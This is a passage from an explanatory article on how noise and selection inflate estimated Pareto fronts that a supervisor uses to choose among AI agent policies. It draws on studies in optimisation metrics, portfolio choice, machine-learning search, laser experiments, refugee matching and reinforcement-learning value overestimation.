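Noise can also put the wrong policies on the estimated front. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) illustrates three errors, which we can reproduce with three of the policies from the first warehouse example. A is truly at (8, 4), B at (6, 7) and C at (5, 6), so B dominates C, and the true front contains A and B.

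An error by exclusion leaves out a policy that belongs on the front. If B's throughput is estimated at 8.5 when it is really 6, B appears to dominate A, and A is left off the estimated front. An error by inclusion keeps a policy that doesn't belong on the front. If C's safety is estimated at 8 when it is really 6, no other policy appears to dominate C, so C stays on the estimated front.

An error by selection can happen even when the map lists the right policies. Suppose A's safety is estimated at 6.5 instead of 4, and every other estimate is correct. The map still correctly lists A and B, but a supervisor who weights the objectives equally picks A, because its estimated total is 14.5 and B's is 13. A's true total is only 12. Branke adds that a supervisor might even pick a dominated policy over the one that dominates it, which would happen here if C's safety were estimated at 9.

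Policies that are close together are often wrongly excluded from the estimated front. For any two neighbours in the twenty-policy warehouse, one wrongly appears to dominate the other on about 45% of maps. Underestimated policies are more likely to be excluded, so the ones that remain are overestimated on average, even before the supervisor chooses a target.

*Global Multi-Objective Simulation Optimization*, by Ondes and Hunter, bounds the error from wrongly including or excluding policies. Suppose every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth on every objective. Then no policy on the estimated front is truly worse than another available policy by $2\delta$ or more on all objectives at once. If the estimated front omits a policy that belongs on the true front, it includes a substitute that is at most $2\delta$ worse on any objective. Both bounds hold even if the errors are correlated across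 objectives.

The guarantee is useful only when $\delta$ is small. In the warehouse, $\delta$ would have to be about 9 to cover all the errors on 95% of maps, so $2\delta$ would be about 18, on a front that spans only 19 units of each objective. Ondes and Hunter found the probabilities in their guarantees very conservative. They allowed the error to exceed their bound in half of all simulation runs, but it did so in at most about 0.04%, even with errors designed to cause trouble. The guarantee covers the true quality of the listed policies but not the estimates beside them, which can still be too high by up to $\delta$.

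Algorithms that search for a front can make the overestimates worse. Many are elitist, meaning they keep the best solutions found so far and discard new ones that look dominated. Fieldsend and Everson, in *The Rolling Tide Evolutionary Algorithm*, explain that a solution with a lucky estimate can enter the stored set and keep better solutions out, and that the final front may look better than anything feasible. Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011), in *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, warn that these overvalued solutions can survive for long periods and stall the search.

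The number of policies on the map is therefore a poor guide to $n$. A map may show twenty policies selected through thousands of noisy evaluations, and every near-tied candidate was another chance for a favourable error.

### Why common scores reward noise

Researchers usually compare algorithms by giving each estimated front a single score. Branke shows that the usual scores can improve as the estimates get worse. One of them, R2, represents possible decision makers by many sets of weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$. In Branke's set-up the objectives are costs, so lower scores are better. For each set of weights, R2 takes the lowest estimated score on the front, and then it averages the results. Branke's alternative, nR2, lets each decision maker choose in the same way but counts the true score of the choice:

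$$\mathrm{R2}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \min_j U(r_j,\lambda_k),\qquad \mathrm{nR2}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m U\big(t_{j(k)},\lambda_k\big).$$

Here $r_j$ and $t_j$ are the estimated and true value vectors of solution $j$, $U$ is the weighted score, and $j(k)$ is the solution that looks best under $\lambda_k$.

A second pair of scores starts from target points on the true front. For each target, the decision maker picks the solution whose estimate is closest. IGD+ measures how far that estimate falls short of the target, and Branke's nIGD+ measures how far the solution's true value falls short. The decision maker here is like a supervisor who has a target in mind but has to pick from the list.

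Branke took one set of solutions and added uniform noise between $-\eta$ and $\eta$ to each objective. Lower is better in every column.

| Noise $\eta$ | R2, from estimates | nR2, what the choice is really worth | IGD+, from estimates | nIGD+, what the choice is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.75 | 12.96 | 6.42 | 6.44 |
| 0.05 | 11.66 | 13.10 | 6.11 | 6.87 |
| 0.1 | 10.18 | 13.19 | 5.52 | 8.17 |
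| 0.2 | 7.06 | 13.41 | 4.23 | 8.32 |

As the noise rises from 0.01 to 0.2, R2 steadily improves, by 45% in total, while the decision makers' real results get steadily worse, by about 3.5%. Branke found the same pattern with a non-linear utility function.

The figures also let us roughly split the disappointment into optimism and loss from choosing worse solutions. At the lowest noise level, decision makers get 12.96, which is probably close to the best they could do. At the highest, they expect 7.06 and get 13.41, a difference of 6.35. About 5.9 of that is optimism, and only about 0.45 comes from choosing worse solutions. This is one small example, but it shows that a badly overestimated front can still lead to fairly good choices.

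Noise improves an R2 score for the same reason that the highest of twenty estimates is too high. The score uses the solution that looks best for each set of weights, so it includes the favourable errors and leaves out most of the others. Hypervolume, the size of the region that a front dominates, has a similar weakness. Measured from the corner (0, 0), the twenty true warehouse policies dominate an area of 210, leaving mixtures aside. If only policy 7 has an error and appears at (7.8, 18.1) instead of (7, 14), the area grows by 14.6. If the same error has the opposite sign, policy 7 appears at (6.2, 9.9), behind its neighbours, and the area shrinks by 1. An algorithm with noisier estimates will therefore tend to report a larger hypervolume.

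Most studies of noisy problems avoid this by calculating the standard scores from the true values of the returned solutions, which are known in artificial test problems. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021), for instance, includes a comparison in which a fitted model identifies the designs it predicts to be Pareto optimal, and the score is the hypervolume of their noiseless values. This removes the reward for noise and penalizes a model that selects poor designs. But it doesn't measure the accuracy of the values shown to the decision maker, so two algorithms that return the same solutions get the same score, even if one reports values so inaccurate that the decision maker picks the wrong solution.

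Fieldsend and Everson measure accuracy separately, using the root mean square distance between the estimated and true value vectors of the returned solutions, which they call noise misinformation. This measure does not distinguish optimistic errors from pessimistic errors of the same size, and it includes solutions that no decision maker would choose.

*MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) brought nR2 to machine learning, in what the paper describes as the first evaluation of its kind in the field. Its algorithm searches for prompts that make a language model accurate at low cost. It estimates both objectives on 300 development examples, and a user with given preferences picks a prompt from those estimates. The researchers then score the chosen prompt on 500 fresh examples and average over 500 sets of preferences. Hypervolume on the fresh examples would not have been enough,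 because it scores the whole set of prompts, while the user has to choose one.

The new algorithm came first on nR2 in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task. It also came first in 8 of 12 on a hypervolume score that excludes any prompt that proves to be dominated on the fresh examples. The main drawback of nR2 is that calculating it requires values close to the truth for every chosen solution and a realistic range of preferences to choose with.

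## How large is the gap on fronts estimated from data?

To measure the gap, researchers compare each option's estimated value with its true value. Some simulate the data, so they set the true values themselves. Others measure the options again on fresh data, which gives a second estimate rather than the true value. Most of this work comes from finance, machine learning and laboratory science, and very little concerns estimates of what an AI agent can achieve.

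### The three frontiers of portfolio choice

Investors have chosen from estimated fronts since the economist Harry Markowitz published his theory of portfolio selection in 1952. They want a high expected return and low risk, which they usually measure by the standard deviation of returns. Economists call the Pareto front of the available portfolios the efficient frontier. Nobody knows the expected returns, so investors often estimate them from past returns.

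Broadie (1993), in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, distinguishes three frontiers. The true frontier shows the best attainable combinations of return and risk. The estimated frontier is the one an investor calculates from data, and the only one that can be observed. The actual frontier shows the true returns and risks of the portfolios on the estimated frontier. The overestimate is the distance between the estimated and actual frontiers.

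In Broadie's first example, five securities have true expected returns between 0.6% and 2.2% a month. He simulated two years of monthly returns and made all his estimates from them. The third security happened to do well, so its estimated return was 4.2% when its true return was 1.4%. The highest point on the estimated frontier put all the money into that security. An investor who chose it would have received 1.4%, the lowest return of any portfolio on the actual frontier. The estimate was 2.8 points too high. Of this, 2.0 points are optimism, because the best security's true return was 2.2%, and 0.8 points are the loss from choosing a worse one.

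Broadie then repeated the simulation 10,000 times. For these runs, he assumed that investors could somehow halve the errors in their estimates of expected returns, so the gaps in the table would be larger for anyone who relied on past returns alone. All figures are in percentage points a month.

| What the investor wants | Return overestimated by (2 years of data) | Risk underestimated by (2 years) | Return overestimated by (10 years) | Risk underestimated by (10 years) |
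|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Mainly low risk | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Mainly high return | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Highest return | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The error is mostly in the quantity the investor optimizes. An investor who minimizes risk gets an unbiased estimate of the return but underestimates the risk by one percentage point, when the true minimum is 5.9%. An investor who maximizes return gets an unbiased estimate of the risk but overestimates the return.

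The gap also grows with the number of securities. With four years of data, an investor who mainly wants a high return overestimates it by 0.39 percentage points a month when there are five securities and by 0.88 points when there are forty. The larger gap is 10.6 points a year, compared with a true return of 26.4% a year for the best security in the simulation.

More data helps, but differences in expected return are very hard to detect. Suppose one security returns 1.5% a month and another 1.0%, each with a standard deviation of 7% and a correlation of 0.5 between them. Broadie calculated that an investor would need almost 27 years of monthly data to have a 90% chance of telling which is better. But expected returns and risks can change over time, and he found strong evidence of such changes over periods longer than 30 years in US data on stocks, bonds and Treasury bills. Using older data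 therefore reduces the noise but may add systematic error.

A portfolio can be close to the true frontier but far from the one the investor wanted. For one fairly return-seeking investor who relied on past returns alone, using 50 years of data instead of two reduced the typical error in the portfolio's true return from 0.62 to 0.15 points, but the typical error in its risk fell only from 1.06 to 0.97 points. Near that investor's best portfolio, the frontier is almost straight, and its slope is close to the rate at which the investor is willing to trade return for risk. Many portfolios there are almost equally good for the investor, so small estimation errors can move the choice a long way along the frontier.

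### A target return that the investor misses

Broadie's investors can only buy securities. Kan and Smith (2007), in *The Distribution of the Sample Minimum-Variance Frontier*, let investors bet against them too, and worked out the gap exactly for independent, normally distributed returns. Their investor names a target return $\mu_p$ and picks the portfolio that seems to reach it with the least risk. On average, the true return of that portfolio is

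$$\mu_g+\phi\,(\mu_p-\mu_g),$$

where $\mu_g$ is the true return of the portfolio with the lowest possible risk. The fraction $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. It rises with the amount of data and falls with the number of assets.

Kan and Smith illustrate their results with ten assets modelled on US stocks from 1926 to 2004, for which $\mu_g$ is 0.745% a month. If an investor aims for 1.4% a month using ten years of data, $\phi$ is about 0.20 and the portfolio's true return averages 0.87%. With fifty years, $\phi$ is about 0.57 and the return is 1.12%, so the investor still misses more than two fifths of the extra return sought above $\mu_g$.

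The target is attainable, since some portfolio does return 1.4% a month with a standard deviation of about 7%. The investor misses it because they use the same faulty estimates to choose a portfolio. A supervisor who names a target can have this problem too, if the agent relies on the estimated set to work out how to reach it.

### Precision and recall on a credit dataset

Machine-learning researchers took up the question much later. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2023) wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explicitly studied how to measure whether a whole front of models holds up on new data. They found two earlier papers that had measured this without discussing or justifying the method. They used 1,000 records from a German credit dataset, in which 30% of the cases belong to the class the model has to detect. The two objectives were precision, the share of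 flagged cases that belong to that class, and recall, the share of that class that the model flags.

The researchers used 600 records for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They tried different settings for a model by random search and used the validation records to determine which settings were on the estimated front. They then scored those settings on the test records.

Some models on the validation front are dominated on the test set, which makes it unclear how to score the front. Dropping them would make the front look too good, because a user might have picked one of them. Feurer and colleagues therefore calculate the hypervolumes of two fronts, both drawn from the models on the validation front. The optimistic front contains the models that none of the others dominates on the test set, and the pessimistic front contains the models that dominate none of the others there.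 They call the difference between the two hypervolumes the approximation gap.

Suppose a map lists three of the warehouse policies, A, B and C, whose true values are (8, 4), (6, 7) and (5, 6). B dominates C, so the optimistic front is A and B, and the pessimistic front is A and C. Measured from (0, 0), the two fronts have hypervolumes of 50 and 42, so the approximation gap is 8.

The approximation gap is different from the overestimate. If every model lost the same amount of recall on the test set, none would newly dominate another, and the approximation gap would be zero even though the whole front had been too high. To see the overestimate, the validation hypervolume has to be compared with the two test hypervolumes:

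| Model and number of settings tried | Validation | Test, pessimistic | Test, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| Random forest, 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| Random forest, 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| Random forest, 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 |
| Linear model, 50 | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.599 |
| Linear model, 100 | 0.594 | 0.563 | 0.580 |
| Linear model, 200 | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.599 |
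| Linear model, 500 | 0.634 | 0.564 | 0.592 |

The validation score never falls as the search continues, because an extra model cannot shrink the area that the front dominates. Between 50 and 500 trials, the random forest's validation hypervolume rose from 0.566 to 0.656, while its pessimistic test hypervolume rose only from 0.565 to 0.572. At 500 trials, the validation figure was 15% above the pessimistic figure and 3% above the optimistic one. The linear model's validation figure was below both test figures at 50 trials, but it was an overestimate from 100 trials onwards.

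These results come from one small dataset and one way of splitting it. The test set contains only about 60 cases of the class to be detected, so recall measured on it has a standard error of about six percentage points. The optimistic hypervolume is probably also too high, because noise in the test set affects which models it includes. The experiment is good evidence that a longer search can improve a front's estimated performance much more than its true performance, but the percentages could be quite different on other data.

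Büssing and colleagues applied the approximation gap to language-model prompts in 2026. They also warn that an algorithm can produce nearly the same front on every run and still overestimate it, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the front is accurate.

### Laser pulses that stopped working

A laboratory can repeat a measurement. Shir and colleagues did this with ultrafast laser pulses, whose shape they controlled through 80 settings. In one experiment, they wanted pulses that produce many ions from the molecule nitromethane at low intensity. Stronger pulses produce more ions anyway, so they looked for shapes that increase the number of ions by some other means. Most of the noise arose because the equipment that shapes the pulses never reproduces the 80 settings exactly.

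The search returned a front that was clearly better than unshaped pulses. When the researchers measured the same settings again, the average results were much worse, and the new front neither dominated the unshaped pulses nor was dominated by them. The most attractive point, which seemed to combine a strong ion signal with low intensity, was apparently an outlier. Its lucky score had also displaced neighbouring solutions from the stored set. Other searches had repeatedly found good pulses in that region, so the researchers lost some real options. They ran this search only once.

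In a second experiment, on a more stable apparatus, the same algorithm again produced a front that the researchers couldn't reproduce. But they could reproduce the fronts from a different algorithm and from a version of the first that remeasured its stored solutions every ten rounds. So the size of the gap depends on both the noise and how the search handles its best results.

Shir and colleagues also simulated a simpler optical problem, in which they could calculate what each solution would achieve without noise. The next table compares hypervolumes averaged over 30 runs of the first algorithm. In the middle column, the settings are about as noisy as in the laboratory.

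| Number of settings | Overestimate, noise variance 0.001 | Overestimate, noise variance 0.01 | Overestimate, noise variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| 80 | 1.8% | 7.3% | 15.7% |

A user would probably be more disappointed than this, because the comparison assumes that the equipment reproduces the settings perfectly. At the highest noise level, errors in the settings lower the average brightness of a bright point by more than 4%.

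### Fronts with fewer real options than they show

In another of these simulations, the estimated front looked excellent, with solutions spread evenly along it. When the same solutions were scored without noise, they fell into a few clusters. The algorithm had stored many slight variations of a few good solutions, and noise had scattered their scores along the whole front. A supervisor given a front like this would see a full range of trade-offs, but most of the choices would lead to one of a few outcomes. Two other algorithms didn't produce these clusters on the same problem, so noise alone doesn't explain the clustering.

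Noise can also make a search look in the wrong places. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* shows this for a common method that chooses each new design by how much it is likely to add to the hypervolume. The standard version treats the scores observed so far as exact. In a test problem with two objectives, where the noise had a standard deviation of 5% of each objective's range, some designs looked Pareto optimal because of lucky scores, and the search spent its budget trying to improve on those scores. The designs it found were bunched together on the true front, with large parts of the front missing.

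Replacing each observed score with a fitted model's best guess didn't prevent the bunching. The researchers' own method averages the expected improvement over many fronts that are consistent with the data. It found a well-spread front and did better than the older methods on noisy benchmarks, including video streaming and car design. Some earlier studies had concluded that accounting for noise made no difference to the search. The new benchmarks measure how much of the front a search misses, but not how much too high its estimates are.

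### Measurements from 2026

Pinterest's live test, with three policies and two objectives, is one of the few recent comparisons between an estimated front and the outcomes its points actually produce. Other work from 2026 looks at a single outcome. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* examines algorithms that assign refugees to cities so that more of them find jobs. Earlier studies had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. The paper's simulation closely resembles the real setting, except that no assignment can do better than a random one. The usual evaluation method, which predicts employment with a fitted model, still estimated gains of about 60%.

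This gap is much larger than those in the laser simulations, and noise is only part of the reason. The fitted models also make systematic errors about people and cities for which there is little data, and the algorithm picks the assignments that those errors make look best. The real programmes may still work. After seeing the criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates that don't rely on such a model, and these supported a gain. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that the researchers sampled from the journal *Management Science*, 53 used the model-based method.

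The curse can be worse for AI systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep any that seem to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates a hypothetical example in which a change lowers performance by one unit and the test noise has a standard deviation of one unit. The change appears to help in about 16% of tests. In those cases, the test overestimates its effect by 1.53 units on average, so the system records an average gain of about half a unit when performance has fallen by one. Keeping every apparent improvement can therefore do harm when most proposed changes are bad.

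These studies do not give a typical gap that a supervisor could subtract from an outcome map. The overestimates tend to be larger when data are scarce, measurements are noisy or the search is wide, but their size varies enormously. Researchers knew the true values exactly only when they simulated the data. With real data, they had to rely on a second noisy measurement. They also chose points by formula or scored the whole front at once, so no one has measured how much worse the gap becomes when a person studies the map and settles on an attractive point.

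## What changes when the map comes from learned agents?

The twenty warehouse estimates were right on average, and the bias came only from the supervisor picking the highest one. A learning agent's estimates can be too high before any supervisor sees them, because many training methods repeatedly take the highest of several noisy estimates. When the supervisor then picks the highest of the results, that choice tends to add more upward bias.

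### A maximum inside the training

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates a value for each action: the total discounted reward that should follow if the agent takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The agent corrects these estimates as it goes. Suppose it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$. It then moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards

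$$r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The agent uses the highest estimate among the actions available in $s'$ as the value of being in $s'$. Smith and Winkler's inequality applies directly to this maximum, so it can be too high on average even if each action's estimate is unbiased.

Suppose $s'$ offers ten equally good actions, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is then 1.54 too high on average, and this bias is present before anyone uses the map. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, simulated this case and found that the bias grows with the number of actions. They also proved that the bias doesn't require independent errors. If the ten errors sum to zero and have a root mean square of one, the highest estimate is still at least a third of a unit too high.

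Suppose a supervisor chooses among twenty such agents, all equally good. Each agent's value on the map is the highest of ten action estimates in its starting situation, so the agent that looks best has the highest of 200 errors, which averages 2.75 standard deviations. Training accounts for 1.54 of this, and the supervisor's choice adds 1.21. The choice would add 1.87 if the map held twenty ordinary unbiased estimates, but it adds less here because the highest of ten errors varies less from agent to agent than a single error does. With the warehouse's noise, the expected disappointment is 8.7, compared with 5.9 for the ordinary estimates.

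The agent also carries inflated values back to earlier situations, where it takes a maximum again. In a simple model, every situation offers ten equally good actions, and each estimate gets a fresh error of the same size on top of what it inherits. The overestimate $b$ of the best-looking action then satisfies

$$b=1.54+\gamma b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{1.54}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, $b$ is about 15 standard deviations. Real agents visit situations repeatedly, which averages out some of the noise, so the model explains the mechanism better than it predicts the size of the error.

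The inflation also differs between policies. With two equally good actions in each situation instead of ten, the same model gives an overestimate of about 5.6. A policy that keeps the robots in situations where many moves are about equally good will therefore look better than an equally valuable policy that leaves them few choices. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that uneven overestimates mislead the agent about which situations are worth reaching, while a uniform overestimate would not change its preferences between actions.

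### Overestimates in Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the problem in DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network calculates the action values. They trained it on Atari video games and compared the values it predicted with the discounted rewards it later collected. In the six games they show, the predictions ended up well above the rewards. In two, the overestimates were extreme, and the agent's scores fell when the overestimates began.

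These games had no randomness, so noisy rewards can't explain the result. The researchers illustrate another cause with ten actions that all have the same true value in every situation. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to exact values at a slightly different set of points. The ten curves erred in different places, and the highest estimate in each situation was almost always above the true value. A more flexible polynomial matched the exact values perfectly but made larger errors between them, which increased the overestimates.

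Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, each learned from different experience. It picks the action that looks best in one set and takes that action's value from the other, so an overestimate in the first set doesn't inflate the value. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted this to neural networks as Double DQN, which uses an older copy of the same network for the second set. This made the estimates more accurate and improved scores on several games.

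However, the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their method trains two sets of estimates that share most of one network. It reduced the overestimate in 42 games and scored better in 47.

With two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low. Scores were still 23% above Double DQN's on the overall measure, compared with 31% for the version with the shared network. Giving each separate network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and made the agents play much worse. Making the estimates more independent therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy.

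The direction of the error can also depend on the training method. If a map combines agents from several methods, the highest estimates will tend to come from the method that overestimates most. A supervisor could reject good agents because their training method produced lower estimates.

### Learned value vectors are estimates

A planner with an exact model of the environment can often calculate a policy's value vector exactly. Learned value vectors look the same on a map, and papers often use the same symbols for both. Hayes and colleagues caution that learned vectors can contain both noise and systematic error, and that neural networks can increase both.

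According to Hayes and colleagues, an error in the best policy's estimate can lead the supervisor to choose a different policy, and an error in the chosen policy's estimate gives the supervisor the wrong idea of what that policy will deliver. They recommend evaluating the policies separately before anyone chooses. A later section examines this remedy.

The map can also depend on when the estimates are read. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) studies agents that must reach a threshold on one objective. With a constant learning rate, new experience keeps moving the estimates by the same proportion of each error, so they stay noisy. The policy that looked best changed frequently and quite often missed the threshold. Gradually reducing the learning rate made both the estimates and the choice of policy more stable.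 A map made from a single snapshot of an agent with a constant learning rate would therefore partly reflect chance in its last few episodes.

### An overestimate that is the same everywhere

An error that shifts the whole map equally doesn't change the choice of a supervisor who uses a weighted sum, but it can make a supervisor with a threshold choose wrongly. Suppose the warehouse supervisor wants the highest throughput with a safety score of at least 10. The right choice is policy 11, at (11, 10). If every estimate is 2 units too high on both objectives, the supervisor chooses policy 13, which appears at (15, 10) but has a true safety score of 8.

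Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested how easily overestimates change a choice. They took the ten Pareto-optimal policies from a version of the submarine game. To isolate the effect of overestimation, they left out the learning and added errors to the policies' true values. They compared three utility functions:

- A weighted sum of treasure and time.
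- A threshold rule, which takes the most treasure among the policies that meet a time limit.
- The Chebyshev distance, which measures each policy's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and favours the policy for which it is smallest.

For each function, they made 1,000 random draws of the weights or the time limit and recorded how often the errors led to a wrong choice. They repeated this with overestimates from 0 to 5.

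Adding the same amount to both objectives for every policy never stopped the weighted sum from selecting the right policy. The threshold rule made many mistakes even with a very small overestimate, and with larger ones it was almost always wrong. In one case with a time limit of 13 steps, a policy collected 18.5 units of treasure in 14 steps. An overestimate of 2.5 made it appear to need only 11.5 steps, which moved it from eighth place to first.

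The Chebyshev distance fell between the other two. An equal overestimate on both objectives shrinks the more heavily weighted shortfall faster, so it can change which policy has the smallest maximum weighted shortfall. Mistakes under the Chebyshev distance also lost the supervisor less value than mistakes under the threshold rule, where a policy just outside the limit can be worth far less to the supervisor than one just inside it.

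The researchers then gave each policy its own random overestimate on each objective, between zero and a set maximum. This led to worse choices under all three utility functions, including the weighted sum, because it changed the ranking of the policies. It also did more harm than giving every policy the same overestimate of the same average size. The threshold rule again did much worse than the weighted sum. The Chebyshev distance led to more wrong choices than the weighted sum, but its average loss was slightly smaller when the overestimates were large.

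Because Vamplew and colleagues chose the errors, the experiment can't show how often real agents would mislead a supervisor. It does show that the supervisor's rule affects how accurate the map must be. Thresholds are a natural way to state safety requirements, and a target region has a similarly sharp boundary. An equal overestimate can also lead the supervisor to choose an unattainable target.

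### When averaging hides a good policy

Learned value vectors can also make a good policy look worse than it is. Vamplew and colleagues show this for a supervisor who judges each run separately, like the commuter who pays a fine for every late arrival. In their example, utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. At one point the agent chooses between two actions that lead to (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), both worth 9.

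If the agent breaks the tie at random, its value vector for the previous step averages the two outcomes and approaches (7, −3, −3). The utility function gives that vector only 5, although every run along this route is worth 9. The agent therefore prefers another route, which is worth 7. More training doesn't help, because the vector correctly estimates the average of the two outcomes.

Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials with each of many combinations of learning rate and exploration. With random tie-breaking, the agents settled on the worse route in the vast majority of trials for a large share of these combinations. Always breaking ties in favour of the same action prevented the mistake in almost 30% of all trials. It didn't remove the problem, probably because the agent's estimate of the best action still changed during training. An outcome map made from these vectors could lead a supervisor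 to reject the better route as well.

### Why a second sample may not help

A common protection against the optimizer's curse is to split the data, choosing a policy with one part and evaluating it with the other. If the only errors are noise, the second estimate is right on average, because its noise is independent of the choice.

Splitting doesn't remove systematic errors that occur in both parts. Suppose half the error variance in the warehouse estimates comes from noise and half from systematic errors that differ between policies. The highest of the twenty estimates is still 5.9 too high on average, and each kind of error contributes half. A fresh run of the chosen policy in the same simulator removes the noise that helped get it chosen, so the new estimate averages 2.95 lower. It is still 2.95 too high on average, and more runs of the simulator won't reveal this remaining error.

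Training can make this worse by searching for behaviour that benefits from the simulator's mistakes. In the simulator where workers never step off the marked paths, an agent may learn to drive fast right beside those paths.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* examines this problem in evaluations that rely on a fitted model. Of the 53 papers in its survey that used one, 35 used the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Almost half of the 53 cited the model's accuracy to defend their results. Four fitted a separate evaluation model to separate data.

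The paper's refugee simulation uses 43 cities with limited places. A person's chance of finding work is the average of a personal score and a city score. Suppose two refugees have personal scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and two cities have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Sending the first refugee to the first city and the second to the second gives chances of 0.7 and 0.2. Swapping them gives 0.5 and 0.4. The expected number of jobs is 0.9 either way. As long as every city is full, no assignment can raise total expected employment.

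The researchers simulated 33,000 past refugees to train the models and 1,000 new ones to assign, and ran the evaluation 250 times. The false gain of about 60% came from boosted decision trees, which one of the original refugee studies had used. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains, but the researchers warn against treating them as safer, because their bias was larger in other versions of the simulation.

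One of the original studies had also checked its result by refitting its model to many random resamples of the training data. The simulation tested this check with 250 resamples for each type of model. Resampling left the bias just as large for the model type that study had used. It reduced the false gain from the boosted trees, but the gain was still substantial. For the third type, the false gain almost disappeared in this version of the simulation, but not in others.

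### Two toy examples

The paper explains the failure with two toy examples. The first, which has unlimited data and no noise, can easily be adapted to the warehouse. Suppose throughput rises in proportion to the robots' speed and reaches 100 at 99% of full speed. Beyond that, the robots collide, and throughput falls in a straight line to zero at full speed. An analyst with data from every speed fits a straight line that starts at zero.

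The fitted line predicts a throughput of 99.5 at full speed, where the true value is zero. The line still fits well on average, explaining about 96% of the variation in throughput with a typical error of less than 6, because the large errors are confined to the top 1% of speeds. But its highest prediction is at full speed, so an optimizer that relies on it will choose that speed. Splitting the data doesn't reveal the error, because both halves give the same line and the same prediction of 99.5.

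The paper concedes that a drop this sudden is unlikely in practice, but argues that a realistic model with many inputs has more places where such errors could go unnoticed.

A more flexible model may not avoid the problem. In the second example, the model has the right form but the data are lopsided. There are two cities, A and B, and a refugee's expected outcome is $bx$ in either one, where $x$ is a personal characteristic that averages zero and $b$ is a positive number that measures how much it matters. Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the characteristic matters everywhere or only in B.

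The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep the estimates stable. The penalty makes the model split the effect evenly, with half applying in both cities and half only in B. Its predictions for B are therefore about right, and its overall accuracy is high because almost all the data come from B. But for A, it predicts $bx/2$ instead of $bx$.

This error makes A look better for anyone with a negative $x$. If $x$ is −1, the model predicts $-b/2$ in A and $-b$ in B. An optimizer that ignores capacity limits assigns everyone with a negative $x$ to A and everyone else to B. If $x$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the predicted average gain is about $0.2b$, but the true gain is zero. A second model fitted to a fresh sample divides the effect in almost the same way, so it predicts almost the same gain.

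Enough data from A would correct the second model, but no amount of data would make a straight line fit the first example. In both cases, accuracy on past decisions is weak evidence of the model's accuracy where the optimizer will use it. The same is true of a learned agent's map if the chosen policy leads the agent into situations that were rare in training.

### The refugee researchers' reply

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by reanalyzing the data from one of the original studies, which several of them had written. They kept that study's predictions and assignments and changed only the evaluation.

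One of their methods, inverse probability weighting, uses only the refugees whom the agency happened to send to the city the algorithm would have picked, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. It makes no predictions about employment. A second method starts from the model's predictions and uses those refugees' real outcomes to correct them. The third is a variant of the second that replaces the general placement probabilities with the share of the algorithm's choices for each city that matched the real placement. The table shows their estimates for the original data, relative to an actual employment rate of 33.7%.

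| Evaluation method | Estimated gain, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original fitted model | 13.2 | not given |
| Real outcomes, weighted | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Model corrected with real outcomes | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Variant of the corrected model | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. The estimates suggest a real gain, but they are too imprecise to rule out a large overestimate. The interval for the weighted outcomes, for example, includes both no gain and twice the gain the original model predicted.

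The researchers also repeated the analysis with refugees from the whole of 2016, a different kind of model and several ways of making the assignments. All the estimated gains were positive, and most of the intervals excluded zero. The fitted model's estimates were sometimes higher than those from the other methods and sometimes lower. In one version, the model predicted a gain of 7.8 points, while the estimate from the weighted outcomes was 1.6. In another, the figures were 6.5 and 10.3. These results don't suggest a consistent overestimate, but many of the same refugees appear in every version, so the versions are not independent confirmations.

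The critics expect this kind of uncertainty with a medium amount of data. About 30,000 past placements are enough to fit a model that looks accurate and stable. But they are spread over 43 cities, and only a few match the algorithm's choices, so a check against real outcomes is imprecise. A supervisor could easily face the same problem with an outcome map, especially if the agent rarely tried the most attractive policies during training.

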